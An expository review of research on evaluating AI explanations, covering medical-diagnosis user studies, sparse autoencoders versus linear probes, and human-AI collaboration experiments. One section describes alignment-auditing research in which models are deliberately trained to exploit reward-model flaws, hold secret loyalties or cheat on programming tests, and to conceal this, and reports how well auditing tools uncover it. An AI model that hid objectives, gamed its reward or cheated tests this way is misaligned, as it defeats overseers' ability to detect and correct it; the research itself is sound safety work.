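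The statistical evidence against the text is moderate. Compared with the basic display, neither its extra benefit when the AI was right (p = 0.18) nor its extra harm when the AI was wrong (p = 0.11) was significant. However, the difference between the accuracy changes in right and wrong cases was significantly larger with the text, at 34.5 points compared with 23.2 for the basic display (p = 0.03). The text was one of three explanations Xu and colleagues compared with the basic display, and this result would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence that the AI itself influenced people is much clearer, since their accuracy fell by nearly 15 points when it was wrong, even without an explanation.

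The text could persuade people without stating anything false about the picture, as one of the misleading cases shows. The classifier had labelled an unusual but harmless mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V's text pointed out that one half of the mole did not match the other, a standard warning sign. Xu and colleagues report that the text rarely cited a sign that was absent, but often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see.

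Dermatologists also rated every explanation for correctness and for how much it could support a diagnosis. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, lay people's accuracy improved by 11 or 12 points more with text than with heat maps. They apparently accepted weak text more readily than weak heat maps. When the AI was wrong and the explanation had good ratings, lay people did 12 points worse with text than with heat maps, so better text did not protect them from the AI's mistakes.

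### Physicians on a harder task

The second experiment had 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years' experience. Every physician typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images. Most of the images showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma of the skin, and the rest showed one of 30 other common conditions. On average, the AI diagnosed 9.5 of the 12 images correctly.

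Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and at least one of the three diagnoses was right in 16.1% of cases. The AI raised the first figure by 21.5 percentage points and the second by 43.5.

Physicians improved most with the basic display and least with the text, nearly the reverse of the order for lay people. In the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with only a prediction. That is true of the averages, but the difference between the basic display and the text was not significant, with a 95% interval from a loss of 21 points to a gain of 4. The result therefore doesn't show that explanations harm doctors.

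When the AI was wrong, no display changed physicians' accuracy by more than about two points. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that physicians resist bad advice.

The evidence for this resistance is weaker than it looks, because the physicians' unaided accuracy was already low. Copying the AI's wrong diagnosis doesn't lower a physician's accuracy on a case they would have got wrong anyway. Lay people chose between two answers and were right about 70% of the time unaided, so bad suggestions could lower their accuracy much more. Xu and colleagues warn that the two experiments are not directly comparable.

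Their measure of deference has a similar problem, because it doesn't separate a habit of agreeing with the AI from a lack of skill. They call participants deferential if they gave no correct answers on the cases that the AI got wrong. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time on every kind of case would have a 0.885², or about 78%, chance of missing two such cases, and so would usually count as deferential. Counting unskilled participants as deferential may partly explain why the deferential participants in both experiments were less accurate before they saw the AI.

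To compare people on the same task, the researchers also tested 320 medical students. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, and about 7 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease. Both differences were significant and are plausible effects of expertise, but greater skill would produce them even if everyone relied on the AI equally. The preprint doesn't show a steady trend with clinical experience, although Columbia DBMI describes resilience as scaling directly with it. Compared with people who had one to three years of experience, those with 10 to 20 years were less often deferential, but those with 5 to 10 years or more than 20 were not significantly different.

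The physicians may also have relied on the AI too little. Someone who copied its diagnosis every time would have been right in 79% of cases, while the physicians' first answers were right in about 33%. But the researchers had picked images on which the AI did well. Without this selection, its balanced accuracy for the four main conditions (the average of its accuracy on each) was only 48%, so the physicians' caution would have been more appropriate.

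The text did have one apparent benefit for physicians, whose confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they had the text (0.49) than when they had no AI (0.08). This could be useful even if the text doesn't improve the first diagnosis, because a physician who knows when to be unsure can ask a dermatologist. Among lay people, the text made confidence match accuracy less well when the AI was wrong.

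Showing the AI's answer first made no difference to final accuracy in either group, but it raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 points among those who saw text. Each of the eight combinations of display and order had only about 19 physicians, so the increase amounts to three or four people. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, much as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommended for apartment prices. The advice is sensible, but the increase in deference adds little support for it.

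### Right advice with a wrong explanation

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) separated whether an AI's diagnosis was correct from whether its explanation was accurate about the image, since either can be wrong when the other is right. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays: the AI's advice alone, or with a heat map, text, or both. The advice named a single finding, such as pneumonia, and was wrong 30% of the time. Participants said whether the finding was definitely, maybe or not present.

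The heat maps came from GradCAM, which earlier work had found the most accurate of the common methods for medical images. The text came from a model trained on sentences from radiology reports, so it included the hedges that radiologists use. Three radiologists rated the clinical correctness of each explanation from 1 to 7. Their ratings did not measure whether the explanation reflected the model's reasoning.

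Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations at the median rating, which gives four combinations:

| | Explanation less correct | Explanation more correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice wrong** | Revealing: the faulty reasons expose the error | Misleading: true statements support a false diagnosis |
| **Advice right** | Confusing: faulty reasons cast doubt on a true diagnosis | Convincing: good reasons support a true diagnosis |

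In one misleading case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and highly rated explanations led participants to agree.

Wrong advice generally came with less correct explanations. A simple comparison of good and bad explanations would therefore also compare right and wrong advice. To separate them, the researchers modelled the probability p of a correct answer as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_A A+\beta_T+\beta_{TA}A+\beta_{TE}E+\beta_{TEA}EA+u_{\text{person}}+u_{\text{image}}$$

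Here A is 1 if the advice is right and 0 if it is wrong, and E is the explanation's correctness rating. Coefficients with a T take a separate value for each display, and the last two terms allow for differences in skill and difficulty. One extra point of explanation correctness changes the log-odds by $\beta_{TE}$ if the advice is wrong and by $\beta_{TE}+\beta_{TEA}$ if it is right. More correct explanations improved accuracy when the advice was right and reduced it when the advice was wrong, so a single coefficient for explanation correctness would hide this difference.

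Over all cases, the four displays did not differ significantly. When the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. If the text was also comparatively correct, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the wrong advice than with no explanation.

Text had the opposite effect when the advice was right but the explanation was poor. Participants then did 6.6 points better with text than with heat maps, because they tended to agree with the AI despite the poor explanation. The lay people responded similarly to weak text about moles. The two experiments used different diseases, participants and text generators, so together they are stronger evidence of over-reliance on fluent text than either is alone.

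The combination of text and heat map was the most useful display when explanation and advice matched (both good or both bad). Participants were then 6.3 points more accurate than with the advice alone. When explanation and advice didn't match, they were 3.9 points less accurate, although that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06). On these estimates, the combination would improve accuracy overall if more than about 38% of the explanations matched the advice. The researchers had picked cases to spread the explanation ratings evenly, so the share in a working hospital could be quite different.

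A more correct explanation is therefore not always more useful to someone checking predictions. Mistakes are easier to spot when their explanations are noticeably worse than those for correct predictions, and a developer who makes every explanation sound equally reasonable removes that clue.

Participants did not recognise which displays helped them. Text was the most popular display, and heat maps ranked last, slightly behind no explanation. Participants judged the AI with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate by design. Explanations also slowed participants down: they spent 36 seconds on an X-ray with the advice alone, 40 with a heat map, and 43 with text or with both.

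The explanations were real ones for particular X-rays, so the effect of a poor explanation can't be fully separated from the effect of an unusual image in participants' answers. Another design, as in the placebo arms of the fraud experiment, keeps the advice and replaces the explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a small test of this kind. Clinicians chose a dose on their own, then with the AI's recommended dose, and then with an added explanation whose features and contributions the researchers had shuffled at random. Nobody told the clinicians the explanations were faulty.

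### What a reader is able to check

A text explanation usually states an observation from which the reader is meant to draw a conclusion. A lay person can see whether a mole is uneven, but needs to know how often harmless moles are uneven too in order to judge whether the unevenness makes this one a melanoma. Without that knowledge, confirming the observation can feel like confirming the diagnosis. Xu suggests a similar mechanism in Zewe's article, saying that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while non-experts may use the explanation to form their opinion.

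This account predicts that people with partial training will catch some errors and miss others, which fits Kayser and colleagues' results. Their participants could read an X-ray, but plausible text still misled them. Medical training alone is therefore not enough protection. Readers need to know the particular signs in the explanation well enough to dispute them.

In Xu and colleagues' study, when the AI was wrong, lay people lost 17.0 points with similar images, more than with heat maps or the basic display. This offers little support for their suggestion that similar images are a safer choice for lay people because pictures encourage comparison. A lay person may not be able to see the difference between an odd mole and an early melanoma, as with the dog breeds in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment.

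Specialists should be best placed to use an explanation, and there is some evidence that explanations help them. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately with explanations than with predictions alone (p = 0.013). The later version reports balanced accuracy of 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and did not change for 22. The averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so the gain could have come from either.

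The benefit did not grow with experience. Among the 61 dermatologists in that analysis, the correlation between self-reported experience and improvement was −0.08. All of them already knew the signs of melanoma, so more experience may not have changed what they could check. An earlier experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), found that explanations significantly increased clinicians' trust and confidence, but the rise in accuracy was not significant.

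Experts do not always benefit from explanations either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when SmoothGrad heat maps were added, which was not a significant further improvement. The neurosurgeons saw the heat maps last, so practice may account for some of that last increase.

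### From selected images to patients

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, the experiment with moles is closest to a human-grounded evaluation. Lay people are the intended users of a self-diagnosis app, but they normally have to decide whether a mole needs a doctor's attention, without a tutorial or a choice of two answers. Melanomas are also much rarer among ordinary people's moles than in the experiment, where they made up half of the moles.

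The experiments with clinicians are closer to application-grounded evaluation, because the participants were plausible users and did part of a real task. Primary care physicians do sometimes receive a photograph from a patient, though they can usually ask questions or arrange an examination. Kayser and colleagues gave participants some context about each patient, but asked about only one finding in an X-ray that might show several. In all these experiments, as in those with dermatologists and neurosurgeons, people judged selected images, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

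That leaves open how explanations affect care in a working clinic. The systematic review rated only eight of its 51 studies at low risk of bias. Those eight included prospective deployments as well as surveys and controlled experiments, so some researchers have done more than test on stored images. But a deployment provides evidence about explanations only if some clinicians see the same predictions without them.

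A live trial would also need to be large. Researchers can include a lot of wrong advice in an online experiment, as Kayser and colleagues did, but they can't ethically do that to patients. The fraud experiment needed about 380 frauds per arm. If a trial needed as many AI errors, and the hospital's AI were wrong about 5% of patients, the trial would have to include about 7,600 patients per arm.

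## Language-model internals: general quality scores and practical tasks

The explanations shown to clinicians and fraud analysts each account for a single prediction. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead study the calculations inside a neural network to try to learn which concepts a language model uses and how it combines them. They can also score a description of these calculations for general quality or check whether it helps with a practical task, such as detecting harmful requests or discovering that a developer has trained a model to flatter its users.

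### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list layer by layer. People can rarely interpret these numbers because one number seldom stands for one concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that rewrites the activations as a combination of features. A feature here is a pattern in the activations, not an input such as a patient's age. The SAE has a dictionary of thousands of features, sometimes a million, but uses only a few at once.

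Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard version as two steps:

$$h=\text{ReLU}(W_E\,x+b_E)\qquad \hat{x}=W_D\,h+b_D$$

Here x is the list of activations, h is the strength of each feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction of the activations from those strengths. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which switches the feature off. Training chooses the weights W and the constants b to minimise

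$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the feature strengths, so it penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the SAE's features should represent.

Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, and the SAE has three features: food with direction (1, 0), France with (0, 1), and French cheese with (0.6, 0.8). The word "brie" produces the activations (3.1, 3.9). Food and France, at strengths 3.1 and 3.9, reconstruct these exactly, and with λ = 0.1 the total penalty is 0.1 × (3.1 + 3.9) = 0.70. French cheese alone, at strength 5, gives (3, 4), which is slightly off, but the total penalty is lower, at 0.02 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.52, so training favours the single feature.

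Researchers then label the features, usually by having a second language model read passages in which a feature is active and write a short description, such as "mentions of living rooms".

### What the general scores leave out

Researchers can measure reconstruction error directly, as the squared difference between x and x̂. They can also put the reconstruction back into the language model and see how much worse it gets at predicting the next word. Karvonen and colleagues define this second score as

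$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{H^*-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0}$$

where H is the model's prediction loss with the original activations ($H_{\text{orig}}$), with the reconstruction ($H^*$) and with zeros in their place ($H_0$). If these losses are 2.0, 2.3 and 12.0, the score is 9.7/10, or 97%.

A good reconstruction can be uninformative. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, by having a separate entry for every possible list of activations. Reading the entries would be no easier than reading the activations.

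Sparsity is the average number of active features, usually between 20 and 200. A short list is easier to read, but optimizing for one can distort the features. In the example, the food feature stays off for "brie" because the cheese feature covers it instead, so anyone using the food feature to find mentions of food would miss some. Karvonen and colleagues call this feature absorption, and it improves the sparsity score. For example, a feature for words that begin with S might respond to 95% of them and fail on an arbitrary 5%.

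The third score tests the label. In SAEBench, a language model sees the label and 14 passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. Four are chosen because the feature is active in them, and ten are chosen at random. This is forward simulation applied to one feature instead of the whole model. A judge that always predicted "inactive" could score around 70%, because it would be right about most of the random passages, so a score near that level is weak evidence that the label is accurate.

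The average label score also ignores how often each feature is active. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, whose 2025 Google DeepMind report is discussed below, describe an extreme case in which most features in an SAE each respond to one particular pair of words, while a few uninterpretable features do all the reconstruction. The average score would be excellent because the word pairs are easy to label, but the features active in a typical sentence would be the uninterpretable ones. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

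Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures, including some closer to practical uses. One measure uses a classifier that identifies people's professions from short biographies but has also learned to rely on gender. The researchers switch off a few SAE features linked to gender and check whether the classifier then identifies professions more accurately.

As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 features to 65,000, reconstruction and label scores generally improved. With most designs, however, switching off a fixed number of features became less effective at removing the reliance on gender, so a developer who chose by the general scores would have picked a larger dictionary that worked worse for this task. The exception was the Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together. It did best on five of the eight measures at the usual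 levels of sparsity, although its reconstruction was slightly worse than that of some other designs. Its advantage in the gender test did not appear in a much smaller language model.

Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the measures into one number, because users need different things. Doshi-Velez and Kim's matrix of tasks and methods also allows for the best method to vary by task.

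*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared SAEs' interpretability scores with their usefulness for steering, which means strengthening a feature to change what the model writes. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was about 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means the SAE with the better interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest for the sparsest SAEs and sometimes reversed for those with many active features. The score is therefore a weak basis for choosing between two SAEs for steering.

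### Why the comparison is with a linear probe

Comparing SAEs with one another can't show whether anyone needs an SAE. Someone who wants to detect a concept and has labelled examples of it can train a linear probe, a linear model that classifies the activations directly. A probe takes little compute to train and doesn't need a dictionary. Like the confidence score in the fraud experiments, it is a baseline the user would have anyway, and the SAE has to improve on it.

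An SAE probe makes the same kind of calculation using a few feature strengths instead of the raw activations. It has no information that the activations lack, and an imperfect reconstruction suggests that the SAE has lost some. Researchers still had reason to expect SAE probes to cope better with scarce, mislabelled or unfamiliar data, because a probe that uses a few meaningful concepts might be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

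Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page. They compared SAE probes with logistic regression (a standard way to train a linear probe) and four other ordinary methods. They measured AUC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

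They tested what SAEs would add to the ordinary methods. For each task, they picked the method that did best on one set of examples, then measured its AUC on another set. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Picking the best of many SAEs on the final test set would have overstated how well SAEs perform, because one of them was bound to score well by chance.

With plenty of training data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. An extra option can lower performance when it performs best on the first set of examples but not on the second. SAE probes also didn't meaningfully improve performance when training examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. With randomly wrong training labels, an SAE probe did no better than logistic regression.

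SAEs often did worse than logistic regression across eight tasks with unfamiliar data, the setting that should have suited them best. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature, with a label that mentioned living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. Testing the label on English passages would not have revealed this failure.

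Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that weak baselines partly explain why some earlier results favoured SAEs. Their SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks when both used only the last word of the text. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use the whole text, then fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could use it too. The percentages fit one, nine and four wins out of 46 tasks, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the unequal comparison clearly helped SAEs. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say that promising results repeatedly misled them until they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

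SAEs did help find faults in data. One feature conflicted with many labels in a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and many of those labels were wrong. The majority vote of three language models differed from about a quarter of the labels in a sample. Logistic regression could also find mislabelled sentences, though the SAE feature was much more accurate on them. Both methods had about the same overall accuracy against the corrected labels, so the feature must have done worse on the sentences that were correctly labelled originally.

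### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues studied how to recognise when a user wants help to do harm, a task that matters to companies running chatbots. They trained probes on harmful and harmless requests, some of which included jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's safety training). They tested the probes on requests from other collections, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some of the harmless test requests looked dangerous, such as an instruction to repeat a harmful text in capital letters.

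Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. No single SAE feature could separate harmful from harmless requests in the training data. Probes using about 20 features could, and they also worked on new requests of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

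Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some information relevant to harmful intent. Reconstruction error treats all parts of the activations alike, so a small average error can hide the loss of information needed for a particular task.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. While inspecting SAE features, they noticed one that responded to question marks, and realised that only the harmless training requests included questions. They corrected this before the main comparison, so the linear probes also benefited from a discovery made with an SAE. They think they could have found the problem with simpler methods if they had spent more time.

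The team decided to give fundamental work on SAEs a lower priority because of several disappointing results, its own and other groups'. It still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour and suggesting hypotheses.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, questioned whether the probing experiments were a fair test of SAEs. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce better probes, because a classifier that relies on few concepts needn't generalise better than one that relies on many. He thought a fairer test would let a person use the feature labels, for example to remove obviously irrelevant features. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, replied that he would have accepted performance slightly below a linear probe's, but that a clear gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

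Marks is right that these experiments don't measure understanding. But they are relevant to a company that wants to detect harmful requests and has labelled examples, and for that purpose the linear probe was better. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried something like his fairer test, in which a language model chose which features to discard as irrelevant. On unfamiliar data, this improved AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks and did not help on a third. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by moving to unfamiliar data.

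### Finding a behaviour that somebody planted

A probe needs labelled examples, but an investigator may not know what to look for. Alignment auditing is the search for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model. Researchers can test auditing tools by training a behaviour into a model and seeing whether investigators can use the tools to find it without being told what it is. This evaluates a tool for one use, and the researchers know the right answer.

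Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such an exercise with human teams in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They had trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, which shows that an audit can work, but four teams are too few to rank the tools. Marks later wrote that searching the training data by meaning, which needs no access to the model's internals, was a good alternative to SAEs in this exercise. This makes the exercise weaker evidence for SAEs than it first seemed.

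People also can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced people with an investigator agent, a language model that can use tools and pursue a task over many steps. They built 56 target models covering 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country's interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They trained each behaviour into models using either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

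The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target in every condition, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It ended each attempt with ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The agent made 16 attempts at each target, for a total of 896 attempts per condition.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
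| Continuing a raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply from forced opening words, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

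The three best tools work without access to the target model's activations. Each makes the target produce text in an unusual format, where its training against confessing may not apply. These formats added nothing on their own but helped when a second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results.

Tools that examined or changed a model's internals helped only on some targets. On the easiest group, where the behaviour came from documents and the training against confessing was weaker, the five internal tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On targets with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. SAEs helped little in any group.

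SAEs clearly helped with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with an SAE, whose features related to government and regulation. With each of three other tools, it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 attempts. This model was among the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to adjust their tools, so the result may overstate how useful SAEs are.

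### Good evidence that did not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored each tool without the agent. In one test, a language model read the tool's output and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In another, a language model that knew the right answer judged whether at least a tenth of the outputs were strong evidence for it. The researchers had used quick tests like these to develop the tools, because full investigations were too expensive to run for every design decision. Tools that did well on these tests often didn't improve the agent's investigations, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

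This was partly because the agent neglected useful tools. In two-thirds of the attempts that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. A standalone test can't detect this neglect because it runs the tool whether or not an investigator would have chosen it.

Other tools distracted the agent. With chat alone, it identified a behaviour related to animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but with Petri's summaries it did so in only 37. It asked the target fewer questions when it had the summaries, and many of those followed up ideas from them. For another behaviour, excessive deference to users, the summaries raised the number of successful attempts from 17 to 41. Steering towards honesty made targets report faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

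The agent also failed to draw the right conclusion from relevant evidence. One target had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which were closely related to this behavior, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for cheating. A judge who already knows the answer can easily see that such a feature is relevant, so the strong-evidence test overstates how much the feature would help an investigator who doesn't know it.

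These results come from one fairly small investigator model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. Allowing ten guesses also makes the task easier than a real audit, where the auditor would have to find out which guess was right. The ranking of tools also depended on the targets. On the hardest group, which learned the behaviour from conversations and had stronger training against confessing, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group most resembles a model that developed a concealed behaviour on its own.

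### Should practical tasks decide?

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on them with proxy tasks. The team recommended starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or a probe, and developing new ones only when those fail. It still saw a place for curiosity-driven research, but with a time limit and a final proxy task to validate the findings.

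Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on models that recognise when someone is testing them, in which simple steering of the activations worked better than complex methods. The probing results also support this position, because comparing SAEs with simple methods showed that their early gains were misleading.

One objection is that nobody can tell in advance which basic research will matter. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. It would be even worse, the commenter adds, if they had considered only plans they expected to work within ten years.

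*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique from 2026, objects to how the pragmatic approach affects researchers' incentives. Interpretability methods require more resources than methods that treat the model as a black box, yet the pragmatic approach judges both on the same tasks. The critique argues that work will then survive because it beat a baseline, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model. Smith and colleagues, discussing their own results, raise the related concern that black-box methods may answer most questions about today's models but not about future ones.

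Marks takes a position between the two. He doubts that a complete and exact account of a model would be much more useful than a rough one, so if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough accounts should be useful already. But he thinks researchers have often chosen tasks where it had little chance of helping. He would look for tasks where people can't collect the labelled data that a probe needs. In his example, switching off SAE features corrects a classifier that relies on gender, without any data labelled by gender. But deleting gendered words later proved to work well too, which he accepts as a sign that the task was easier than he had thought.

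The argument from Newton and Darwin is a good reason to fund research before anyone knows its uses, but it doesn't justify leaving the research untested. People could check Newton's mechanics against the motions of the planets without having a practical use for it. Researchers can similarly test claims about a model's internals by building activations from features they already know. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper, tested four leading designs this way. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. This is evidence against using those designs to gain basic understanding, even if one ignores their performance on practical tasks.

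## When explanations help, and what pooled studies show

Heat maps did not help lay people reject wrong labels on everyday photographs, but they have improved some people's work. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested heat maps on workers at a Siemens electronics factory in Switzerland and on radiologists in the United States. Everyone saw an AI's score for each image, from 0 to 100, and the researchers randomly chose who would also see a heat map. Any difference between the groups should come from the heat map, but because there was no placebo map, some of it may have come from having something extra to look at.

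### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The 48 factory workers each judged 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Each image appeared next to a reference image of a faultless board. The heat map marked places where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one. The 113 radiologists each judged 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lung lesion. Their heat map marked the regions that mattered most to the AI's score.

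Approving every board would have been right 86% of the time, so the researchers used balanced accuracy (the average over faulty and clear images).

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
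| Right predictions accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points for the workers (p = 0.001) and 4.7 points for the radiologists (p = 0.01), and neither group took longer with them. These gains are large compared with most results for explanations. About 73% of the workers with heat maps also did better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

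Both groups improved, but the workers accepted more right predictions and fewer wrong ones, while the radiologists accepted more of both. The gap between the percentages of right and wrong predictions accepted grew from 80 to 96 points for the workers, but only from 30 to 33 for the radiologists. Senoner and colleagues attribute the benefit partly to experts overruling the AI more often when it was wrong, but only the factory workers did this. The radiologists improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms. The published figures imply that they reported a lesion on about 32% of clear X-rays with the score alone and 23% with heat maps.

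The evidence on error detection comes from very few images. The AI's accuracy figures imply that it misjudged five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays. On average, workers with heat maps therefore rejected about 0.5 more of the AI's five mistakes than workers without them, while radiologists with heat maps rejected about a third of a mistake fewer than those without. The workers' improvement was statistically significant, but a different set of five mistakes might have been harder or easier to spot.

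The reference image may explain why the workers did so well. When the heat map marks a component, a worker can compare it with the same component on the faultless board and see whether the AI has found a defect or only a speck of dust. A radiologist deciding whether a marked shadow is a lesion has no faultless image of the same patient's chest to compare it with. The researchers also gave the factory task to lay people recruited online, who gained 6.3 points from heat maps, nearly as much as the workers. That makes sense if the reference image supplied most of the knowledge needed to check the AI.

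### Mazes and the cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) varied how much work it took to check an answer. Across five experiments, 731 crowd workers had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw a marked route to the suggested exit, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

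The first experiment had 340 participants and used mazes of 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side. Marked routes reduced over-reliance in the large mazes but made no clear difference in the small and medium ones. The published estimate for the large mazes appears to be in log-odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were almost six times as high without the marked route, with a 95% interval from about 2.4 to 16.

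Other participants got the same route in words ("left, up, right"). Over-reliance was higher with written routes than with marked ones, and no lower than with the suggestion alone. In a small exploratory version, the marked route turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this never accepted a wrong suggestion, though each had only about three chances to.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by suggesting that people weigh effort against likely reward. A person can accept the suggestion without checking it, check it, or solve the maze alone, and chooses whichever seems most worthwhile. On this account, over-reliance is a choice that people change when the effort required changes, rather than a fixed weakness of human thinking.

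We can put a simple version of the account into symbols. Let R be the reward for a right answer, a the AI's accuracy, s the effort of solving the maze and c the effort of checking the route. Assume that solving always gives the right answer, that checking always exposes a mistake, and that anyone who finds a mistake then solves the maze. The three choices are worth

$$U_{\text{accept}}=aR\qquad U_{\text{solve}}=R-s\qquad U_{\text{check}}=R-c-(1-a)s$$

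Suppose the reward is 10, effort is measured on the same scale, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Solving a small maze takes 1 unit of effort, and solving a large one takes 6. Checking a marked route takes 0.5 units in either maze, while checking a written route takes 1 in a small maze and 3 in a large one.

| | Accept | Solve alone | Check marked route | Check written route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
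| Small maze | 8.0 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 8.8 |
| Large maze | 8.0 | 4.0 | 8.3 | 5.8 |

In a small maze, it is worth solving the maze or checking the route, so people should catch mistakes with or without an explanation. In a large maze, a written route takes too much effort to be worth checking, so people should accept the suggestion unless they have a marked route. People in the experiments behaved this way in both sizes of maze.

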